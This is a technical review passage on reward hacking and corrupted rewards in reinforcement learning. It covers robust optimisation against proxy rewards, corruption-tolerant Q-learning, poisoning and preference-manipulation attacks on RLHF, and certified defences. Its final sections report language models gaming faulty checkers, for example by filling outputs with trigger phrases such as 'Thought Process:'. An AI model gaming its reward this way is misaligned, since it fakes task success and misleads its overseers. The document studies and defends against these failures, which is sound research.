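ORPO's formula is a lower bound on the true gain, and the exact worst case can be better. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, compute the exact worst case and train the agent to maximise it. Their reward set contains every reward function R that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the reference policy's behaviour and correlation r with the proxy. (Any other fixed mean and standard deviation would shift and rescale all the worst-case scores equally, so the best policy would stay the same.)

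One obstacle is that a policy's score averages R over the new policy's behaviour, while the constraints average it over the reference policy's. A change of measure puts both on the same footing:

Σ ψ(s, a) R(s, a) = Σ ψ_ref(s, a) L(s, a) R(s, a).

An imagined adversary now has to choose R to minimise a linear function. The mean and the correlation fix one part of R. The standard deviation fixes the length of the rest, which therefore lies on a sphere. A linear function on a sphere has no misleading local minima, so the adversary's best choice has a formula:

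R*(s, a) = r R̃(s, a) − √(1 − r²) · (L(s, a) − 1 − p R̃(s, a)) / √(χ² − p²).

The first term is the part of the true reward that the correlation ties to the proxy. In the second term, the adversary uses its remaining freedom to lower the reward wherever the policy goes more often than the proxy can account for. Averaging R* over the new policy's behaviour gives the worst-case score, which the agent maximises:

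r p − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − p²).

The reference policy scores 0 under every reward in the set, so this is also the guaranteed gain over it. The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set and the new policy never visits a pair the reference policy doesn't.

With r = 0.6 and p = 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.6 − 0.8√(χ² − 1), which is 0.2 if χ² is 1.25 and −0.2 if χ² is 2. Policies with the same proxy score can differ in χ². For example, suppose there is one state with four actions, and the reference policy takes each a quarter of the time. The rescaled proxy is 1 for actions A and B and −1 for C and D. Any policy that never takes C or D has p = 1.

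| Share of A and B | χ² | ORPO's bound | Exact worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 68% and 32% | 1.25 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 85% and 15% | 2.00 | −0.22 | −0.20 |
| 100% and 0% | 3.00 | −0.64 | −0.53 |

In the last three rows, the worst-case reward function assigns −0.53 to A, 1.73 to B and −0.6 to each of C and D. The proxy gives no reason to prefer A to B, so favouring A adds risk without any benefit. A policy that splits evenly between A and B scores 0.6 under every reward function in the set.

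ORPO's bound is too pessimistic in every row, but it always has the same sign as the exact worst case, because both are positive exactly when p is greater than √((1 − r²)χ²). The two methods therefore certify the same policies as improvements on the reference policy and differ only in how they rank those policies.

### Estimating the occupancy ratios

In a large environment, nobody can compute L directly. Both methods train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the new policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's. If it does this as well as possible, its output for each pair is the logarithm of L. In each round of max-min training, the agent

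1. collects behaviour from its current policy,
2. updates the discriminator,
3. estimates p and χ²,
4. adjusts the policy to raise the worst-case score, using the standard algorithm PPO.

The agent estimates p² from two independent batches, because squaring a single noisy average would bias the estimate upward. RLHF needs no discriminator, because each episode is a single prompt and response, and the language model supplies the probability of the response.

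Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's original code barely trained the discriminator. In Traffic, the discriminator's loss stayed near 1.4, about what it would get by guessing. With many more updates per round, the loss fell below 0.2. They therefore also tested ORPO with this longer discriminator training, to separate the effect of the extra training from that of the new objective. The table gives training times on a single desktop graphics card.

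| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original ORPO | 5 h | 14 h | 7 h | 1 h |
| ORPO with longer discriminator training, or max-min | 10 h | 19 h | 37 h | 1 h |

The methods in the second row have run times within an hour of each other, so the extra time comes from the discriminator. The worst-case objective adds almost no time because it can be computed from a formula.

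Liu and colleagues also prove that, if the true ratios are bounded and the discriminator can represent them, the bound on the error in the estimated ratios shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of samples. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data. They also show that training approaches a policy that small adjustments no longer improve, though this policy may still be far from the best one.

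### Rewards built from known features

The set of all r-correlated rewards includes many that no designer would intend. Liu and colleagues' linear version shrinks this set by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The adversary then chooses only the weights, which must be nonnegative, under the same constraints on the mean, standard deviation and correlation.

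The method first transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance under the reference policy. Each worst-case weight then has a simple formula with three unknown multipliers, which standard software solves for numerically. However, the formula keeps the weights on the transformed features non-negative, which is a different condition from keeping the original weights non-negative. With d features, the transformation takes memory proportional to d² and time proportional to d³. If the candidate rewards were neural networks, there would generally be no formula, and the agent would have to train an adversary alongside the policy.

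Liu and colleagues suggest that designers could inspect the worst-case weights to find weak points in a proxy. This calls for caution, because the weights in their Traffic experiment differed between training and evaluation. During training with the linear method, acceleration had the largest weight, and the weight on distance between cars fell to almost zero. When they evaluated the finished policy, distance had a weight of 0.76 and acceleration 0.07.

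### Results in the five environments

Liu and colleagues trained every policy on the proxy alone and then measured each policy's true score. Their reference scores differ from those of Laidlaw and colleagues, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Glucose scores are again in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO, longer discriminator training | Max-min | Linear max-min |
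| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 | −9.90 |
| Glucose | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | – |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | – |
| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | – |

Max-min beat the reference policy in every environment, but it beat the original ORPO in only two of the five, Pandemic and Glucose. ORPO with the longer discriminator training did about as well in those two, so most of the improvement probably came from the better discriminator. The linear version was the best method in Pandemic and close to the best in Traffic.

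In RLHF, Liu and colleagues also tried a reward-model ensemble, which averages several reward models in the hope that their errors cancel out. They trained five copies of the small reward model on the same preference data with different random seeds. The ensemble's true score was 16.12, which is 0.15 above the reference policy, while max-min improved on that policy by 0.35 and ORPO by 0.54. Averaging cannot remove errors that all five models share, and models with the same starting point and data probably share many. Max-min can also use an ensemble's average as its proxy.

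Max-min has a much larger advantage in the worst-case scores, which are measured in standard deviations. Each score uses the value of r that Liu and colleagues chose for that environment and excludes pairs the reference policy was found never to visit.

| Environment | ORPO | ORPO, longer discriminator training | Max-min | Linear max-min |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 | −11,900 |
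| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 | −682,000 |
| Glucose | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 | – |
| Tomato | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 | – |
| RLHF | −1.84 | – | −0.10 | – |

Max-min is trained to maximize the worst-case score, so a lead on that score is better evidence that the training worked than that the policy is good. The training worked only partly, since the reference policy's worst-case score is 0 by construction, which is higher than every entry in the table. In Traffic, Pandemic and Glucose, training started from the reference policy and moved to policies with lower worst-case scores. The true scores did improve, but the theorem did not guarantee any of those gains.

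The sizes of these numbers are also doubtful. Under the formula, the worst-case score of a fixed policy with a large penalty term can differ by a factor of only about 2.3 between r = 0.1 and r = 0.9. Liu and colleagues report −2,795 and −22 for their Traffic policy, a factor of 127. Errors in the estimated occupancy ratios may explain the discrepancy.

If the adversary can choose only weights on the proxy's features, the linear version has worst-case scores of 0.20 in Traffic and 0.65 in Pandemic. These are the only guaranteed gains in the main comparisons. If the adversary can use the true reward's features, some of which the proxy lacks, the scores fall to −0.12 and −0.17.

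Liu and colleagues defend their emphasis on the worst case by pointing out that the true reward in each test is only one of many possible rewards. They also tested average performance in Traffic and Pandemic by drawing 1,000 random sets of feature weights at each of several correlation levels. Max-min had the highest average score and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels, and the linear version did best at some levels. These results are better evidence of robustness than the worst-case scores, because max-min does not directly optimise the average.

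### When r is a guess

A designer who doesn't know the true reward cannot compute its correlation with the proxy. Liu and colleagues trained policies with r set from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and say they kept the value with the best worst-case score. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 in Traffic to 0.9 in Glucose. This procedure doesn't use the true reward. ORPO's tuning does, which gives ORPO an advantage when the methods are compared on true scores. However, the procedure scores each policy against a different set of rewards, and a larger r usually means a weaker adversary.

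The choice of r matters a great deal. The next table shows how many of the nine values of r gave a policy with a better true score than the reference policy. For ORPO, Liu and colleagues converted each r into a penalty strength.

| Environment | Max-min | ORPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | 2 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Pandemic | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Glucose | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Tomato | 5 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

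By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, max-min therefore led to reward hacking in 23 of 36 cases and ORPO in 21. The comparison disadvantages ORPO because the nine values of r translate into a narrow range of penalty strengths. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ORPO needs a wider search, and ORPO had the best true score in Tomato with its recommended settings. ORPO's failures in Pandemic were slight, with every score within 0.6 of the reference policy's, whereas max-min's scores fell as low as −19.3.

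Liu and colleagues say that a small r makes training too conservative and a large r makes it rely too much on the proxy. With r = 0.1, max-min's true score in Traffic was −1,428, far below the reference policy's −1,004. Excess caution would explain a score close to the reference policy's, so an inaccurate discriminator or a failure to find the best policy seems a likelier cause. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with an r of about 0.3 to 0.4, but at r = 0.4 max-min did much worse than the reference policy in Pandemic (−19.2 against −12.0) and Glucose (−113.5 against −79.7, in thousands).

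They also propose two more principled approaches. One is to estimate r from a sample of state-action pairs whose true reward someone has measured, then plan with the lower end of the confidence interval. If 100 independent pairs show a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. At r = 0.46, the policy in the four-action example that takes A 68% of the time is still guaranteed to gain, but only by about 0.01. The guarantee also covers every higher r, because the policy's proxy score is above the reference policy's.

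The other proposal, which Liu and colleagues have not tested, is to minimise the largest regret over all values of r. Regret at a given r is the shortfall from the best worst-case score available at that r. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) also uses regret, and treats the learned reward in RLHF as a misspecified objective.

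### States the reference policy never visits

A correlation under the reference policy provides no information about state-action pairs that policy never visits. The adversary can make the reward there arbitrarily low, so a strict maximin agent must avoid those pairs whether they are good or bad, as the robot in inverse reward design avoided lava. In Tomato, the reference policy takes random actions 10% of the time to leave some room for improvement.

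Pairs that the reference policy rarely visits are penalized nearly as heavily. If the reference policy spends a millionth of its time on a pair and the new policy spends 1%, the occupancy ratio is 10,000, and this pair alone adds about 100 to χ². With r = 0.6, the penalty is then about 8 standard deviations if p is small.

In their evaluation, Liu and colleagues leave out the pairs that the reference policy apparently never visits, and report separately how much time each policy spends on them. In Traffic, the share of time was 0.04% for the original ORPO, 0.02% for ORPO with longer discriminator training, and zero for max-min. In Pandemic and Glucose, the discriminator found no such pairs for any policy. Liu and colleagues suspect it may have missed them, and leave better detection to future work.

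Tomato is small enough to count visits directly. ORPO with longer discriminator training had a better worst-case score than max-min, −1.09 against −1.37, but it spent about three times as much time on unvisited pairs. Liu and colleagues conclude that max-min is more robust once those pairs are taken into account. By their figures, that is true only if the reward at an unvisited pair can fall below about −13,500 standard deviations.

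## Learning from reward samples when some are corrupted

An agent that learns by trial and error gets a new reward sample each time it visits a state-action pair. If most of those samples are genuine, the agent can use them to detect the false ones. This approach doesn't require knowing why samples were corrupted, unlike the defence that exploits an attacker's wish to change as little as possible. It only requires assuming a limit on the corruption, and researchers use several kinds of limit.

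| Limit | What can go wrong within it |
| --- | --- |
| Share of samples | Each reward is false with probability ε, and a false reward can have any value |
| Total budget | An attacker alters at most a fixed number of samples, or changes them by at most a fixed total |
| Number of episodes | An attacker replaces at most K whole episodes in a recorded dataset |
| Fixed noise pattern | Each true reward turns into each false one with a fixed probability |

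The harm also depends on how the false samples are chosen. Suppose 2% of all samples are false and the agent visits one pair 1% of the time. If faults strike at random, about 2% of that pair's samples are false. An attacker who can choose the samples could falsify every reward the agent sees there, and averaging would not help. Averaging also fails for the short-circuiting shower sensor that Everitt and colleagues describe, because the sensor gives the same false reading on every visit.

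### An average that survives a huge false reward

Suppose an agent has ten reward samples for one action. Nine are genuine: 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, with a mean of 1. The tenth is a false reward of −10,000. The plain mean of all ten is −999.1. A trimmed mean drops the lowest and the highest sample and averages the other eight, which gives 0.96.

If a subtler attacker chooses a false reward of 0.7, the agent drops one of the two 0.7s and again gets 0.96. The trimmed mean stays between 0.96 and 1.04 whatever the false reward is.

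### Corruption-tolerant Q-learning

Q-learning updates its estimates with each reward as it arrives, so it has no such protection. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, proved that an attacker who alters a small fraction of the rewards can make its errors arbitrarily large. Their later algorithm, in Maity and Mitra (2025), *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, handles agents that visit one pair at a time. At each step, the agent

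1. adds the observed reward to a stored list for the current state-action pair,
2. computes a trimmed mean of that list,
3. replaces the result with 0 if it is implausibly large, since a trimmed mean can occasionally fail,
4. makes the usual Q-learning update with this number instead of the observed reward.

Let λ be the share of time the agent spends on its least-visited pair, and let σ be a known bound on both the size of the average rewards and their standard deviation. After T steps, the largest error in any action value is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, of order

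σ / (λ^1.5 · (1 − γ)^2.5 · √T) + σ√ε / (λ(1 − γ)).

The first term shrinks as the agent gathers data. The second does not, but it depends only on how often rewards are false, not on how large the false ones are.

No algorithm can remove the √ε error term. Maity and Mitra show this with two worlds that look identical to the agent, each with one state and one action. Suppose ε is 1%. In the first world, the true reward is always 0, and the attacker reports 10 whenever it can. In the second, the true reward is 10 about 1% of the time and 0 otherwise, and the attacker reports 0 whenever it can. In both worlds, the agent sees a 10 in 1% of steps. The average true reward is 0 in the first world and about 0.1 in the second, so any estimate is off by at least 0.05 in one of them. With γ = 0.9, that is an error of at least 0.5 in total discounted reward.

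The lower bound matches the second term except for the factor 1/λ, which can be large. The main test environment has 25 states and 10 actions, so λ is at most 1/250. With γ = 0.7, rewards of up to 10 and ε = 1%, the second term is at least 833 before any constant factor. No action value can exceed 33, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee in this test.

The algorithm nevertheless did well there. With 0.1% to 1% of rewards shifted by −10,000, ordinary Q-learning had large errors, while the robust version came close to the true values. This attack hits every state-action pair equally often, so on average it lowers all action values by the same amount and does not change their ranking. Tests on standard small tasks are more informative about behaviour. In one, an attacker reported a huge positive reward in 10% to 30% of the agent's falls off a cliff. Maity and Mitra judged the learned policy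 on the true rewards, and the robust version again did better.

If genuine rewards contain no noise, the agent can recover them exactly by taking the median, as long as fewer than half the samples are false. With noisy rewards, it needs an upper bound on ε and an estimate of λ. A second version of the algorithm doesn't require σ.

The method has considerable overhead. The agent stores every reward it has seen and recomputes a trimmed mean at each step. The theory also requires the agent to treat all rewards as 0 during an initial period. In a million-step run on the 25-state grid, with equal visits to all state-action pairs and 95% confidence, this period lasts about 343,000 steps. When successive states depend on each other, the analysed version discards most of its samples.

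### Learning the noise pattern

In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) assume a fixed noise pattern that the agent doesn't know. They divide the range of rewards into bins. A table called a confusion matrix gives the probability that noise moves a reward from one bin to another. A neural network, the critic, uses the state, action and next state to predict how often the observed reward falls in each bin. The agent assumes that the most likely bin is the true one and moves the observed reward there.

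For example, suppose rewards run from 0 to 10 in bins of width 2. The true reward is 7.3, but the noise moves it down three bins to 1.3. If the critic has learned that rewards for this transition usually fall between 6 and 8, the agent moves the reward back up three bins and recovers 7.3.

The true bin only has to be the most common one. The method can therefore handle noise that affects more than half of the samples, where a median would fail, if the false rewards are spread over several bins. But if an attacker changes rewards near 7 to rewards near 1 in 60% of cases, the critic learns the wrong bin, and the agent then changes the genuine rewards to match it.

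Rare good rewards are also a problem because they look like noise early in training. Chen and colleagues therefore penalise the critic more for predictions that are many bins away from the observed reward. In a simulated running task, this raised the average score from 852 to 2,127.

When the number of bins is unknown, the agent trains several critics, each with a different number of bins, and chooses among them by comparing their prediction losses. In 48 tests on four simulated robots, with 10% to 70% of rewards moved to other bins, this version came within 5% of the best score in 44. Two alternatives also lacked prior information, and the better one did so in 12. With continuous noise, which doesn't follow the bin pattern, the method still came within 5% of the best score in 10 of 12 cases, and it did about as well as the others on clean rewards. Chen and colleagues prove that enough bins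 can approximate any noise pattern, but they give no bound on the agent's final score. The overhead comes from training the extra critics alongside the agent.

### Practising against attackers

An agent can learn from experience how to treat suspicious rewards instead of relying on a fixed estimator. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained a transformer to do this against learned attackers. Their main test has one state and five actions whose average rewards lie between 0 and 1. An attacker can alter 40% of the rewards, within a budget on the size of the changes. The table shows total regret over 500 steps, measured in true reward. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167. Both attackers were trained to hurt the adversarially trained agent. The fixed attacker always changes an action's reward by the same amount, while the adaptive one takes the agent's past behaviour into account.

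| Agent | Adaptive attacker | Fixed attacker | No attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer trained against adaptive attackers | 37.1 | 38.0 | 21.3 |
| Transformer trained against fixed attackers | 88.1 | 22.8 | 13.8 |
| Transformer without adversarial training | 97.9 | 61.6 | 12.1 |
| Thompson sampling (a standard algorithm) | 90.2 | 106.3 | 9.1 |
| Trimmed-mean algorithm | 85.1 | 88.4 | 15.8 |

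An adaptive attacker largely defeats the agent trained only against fixed attackers. Against the adaptive attacker, that agent does no better than the trimmed-mean algorithm, given an uncertainty of about 20 in each result. Training against adaptive attackers fixes this but raises regret when there is no attack.

The trimmed mean does badly because it can't handle 40% corruption. It drops 40% of an action's rewards at each end. If all the false rewards are at the bottom, only the lowest third of the genuine ones remains, and its average is about 0.33 too low. An attacker can raise a bad action's estimate by the same amount, which is enough to reverse most of the differences between actions. When the changes were random instead of learned, the trimmed mean had a regret of 32, lower than both adversarially trained transformers.

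In a grid with two goals, the adversarially trained agent collected at least 239 points under every attack, while the transformer without adversarial training scored as low as 143.5. Without an attack, the adversarially trained agent scored 267 and the other transformer scored 307. In one training round, the attacker raised the reward at the better goal from 2 to 3, a value the agent had never seen, and the agent went to a low-reward square instead. By the next round, it had learned to ignore this change.

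Adversarial training adds only 0.4 to 0.6 hours on a graphics processor to the 3.4 hours of ordinary training for the five-action problem. Errors in the optimal actions supplied for training are a bigger problem. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of those actions with the second-best ones, regret under a fixed attack rose from 24 to 41.

### Certification by voting

An earlier method, *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), offers a guarantee for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes. It splits the episodes into separate parts, trains a policy on each part and lets the policies vote on every action. Adding or removing one episode affects only one part, so K such changes can alter at most K votes. If the winning action leads by more than 2K votes, those changes cannot alter the decision.

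Suppose 50 policies vote, with 30 for braking and 12 for accelerating. The lead is 18, so the decision to brake is safe against 8 changes. Replacing an episode counts as two changes, one removal and one addition, so the attacker can replace four episodes without changing the decision. The false episodes may contain any states, actions and rewards.

COPA can also certify a minimum total reward in deterministic environments by searching through every course of events the attacker could cause. One variant adds up votes over several recent steps. This strengthened the guarantees in the video game Freeway, where the right action rarely changes from one step to the next, but often weakened them in Breakout and in a driving task. With this variant, finding the exact set of actions an attacker could cause is NP-complete, so COPA uses a larger set that is easier to compute.

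The vote requires training 50 policies, each on about a fiftieth of the data. It guarantees only that the decision is the same as it would have been with clean data, not that the decision is good. A sensor fault that affects every recording exceeds the limit on how many can be corrupted before the guarantee fails. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most other results on such general poisoning are theoretical analyses of simplified settings.

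### Corrupted preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the samples are people's choices between two behaviours. A standard model says that a person prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first behaviour's reward minus the second's. The agent infers the rewards from these choices. Yang, Lyu and colleagues, in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, study an attacker who intercepts people's answers while the agent is learning. The agent asks people to compare each new behaviour with a fixed reference. The attacker leaves the answer alone if the target policy could have produced the new behaviour, and otherwise answers as if that behaviour earned no reward. The agent therefore learns to prefer the target policy and then rarely asks about other behaviours, so the attacker has few answers left to falsify.

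The defence assumes a known limit on the number of altered answers and raises the agent's reward estimates accordingly, so that the agent keeps exploring behaviour the attacker may have made look worse. Suppose 53 of 100 answers favour a behaviour, which suggests a reward difference of 0.12. If the attacker may have altered 20 of them, up to 73 of the original answers may have favoured it, which would suggest a difference of 1.0.

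Yang and colleagues prove that the defence works against any attacker within the budget, and their simulations support this. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who exceeds the budget, but setting the budget too high makes the agent spend more time on bad behaviour. Yang and colleagues also point out that most robust methods for fixed preference datasets assume noisy answers, not answers chosen to mislead.

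### Faulty automatic checkers

Many language models now learn to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, usually with the GRPO algorithm. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program or another model checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group average more likely.

A checker can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). If these errors happen at random with probabilities p₊ and p₋, a right answer earns 1 − p₋ on average and a wrong one earns p₊. The difference is

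J = 1 − p₊ − p₋.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how the share w of wrong answers to a question changes during training:

rate of change of w = −η · (J/s) · w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the reward. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and the errors only slow this down. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. Experiments with a small model learning to write Python showed the predicted switch at J = 0.

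The slowdown can be severe. With a perfect checker, ten times as much training eventually reduces the share of wrong answers a hundredfold. With any false negatives, it reduces the share only tenfold, because the checker keeps rejecting some right answers even when nearly all answers are right. Real training also stops at some point, so a slowdown can lower the final score. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the Python model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

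Real checkers differ widely in accuracy. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was about 0.90. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was about 0.50. Settings also matter, as four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in a different but equivalent form.

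J doesn't fully predict how well a model learns, even when the errors are random. One 7-billion-parameter model reached 72% on a maths test when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, against 76% with clean rewards. A different model of similar size collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found similar variation when it replaced correct answers with each model's own most common mistake. Some combinations of model and subject tolerated 70% wrong answers, while others got worse at 50%.

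Some of the apparent tolerance to noise may arise because some supposedly wrong answers are actually correct. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests whether the tolerance remains when all of these answers are wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of the answers in one supposedly wrong set were correct. Training only on truly wrong answers lowered the score on the maths test by 9 points.

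### When the agent seeks out the errors

A limit on the share of false rewards is not enough if the agent can change that share. Suppose a checker accepts any answer that contains a certain word, and one answer in a thousand contains it. Almost all rewards are correct at first, so J is close to 1. But the word always earns a reward, so training makes it more common, until nearly every answer contains it and the reward no longer depends on whether the answer is correct.

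*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests errors of this kind on simple tasks and concludes that overall error rates and J predict their effects poorly. The survey gives figures for three arithmetic experiments. With a correct checker, the model got 85.6% of answers right. When the checker also accepted wrong answers that began with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When it instead accepted wrong answers containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

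This also happens with checkers used in practice. One judge tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

The estimators for random corruption offer little protection here. If the error rates are known, subtracting p₊ from each reward and dividing by J removes the bias on average. But standard GRPO already subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, so this correction cancels out. Voting among several judges helps less than the number of judges suggests, because their errors overlap. Nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent judges.

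Better checkers can help. Correcting false negatives raised one model's accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. In another experiment, a model learned to fool a judge that writes out its verdict, but not one that only outputs a score. But a checker that passes a test before training may fail later. As the models writing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers that one checker caught fell from 68% to 17%. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested most remedies against only one kind of error.
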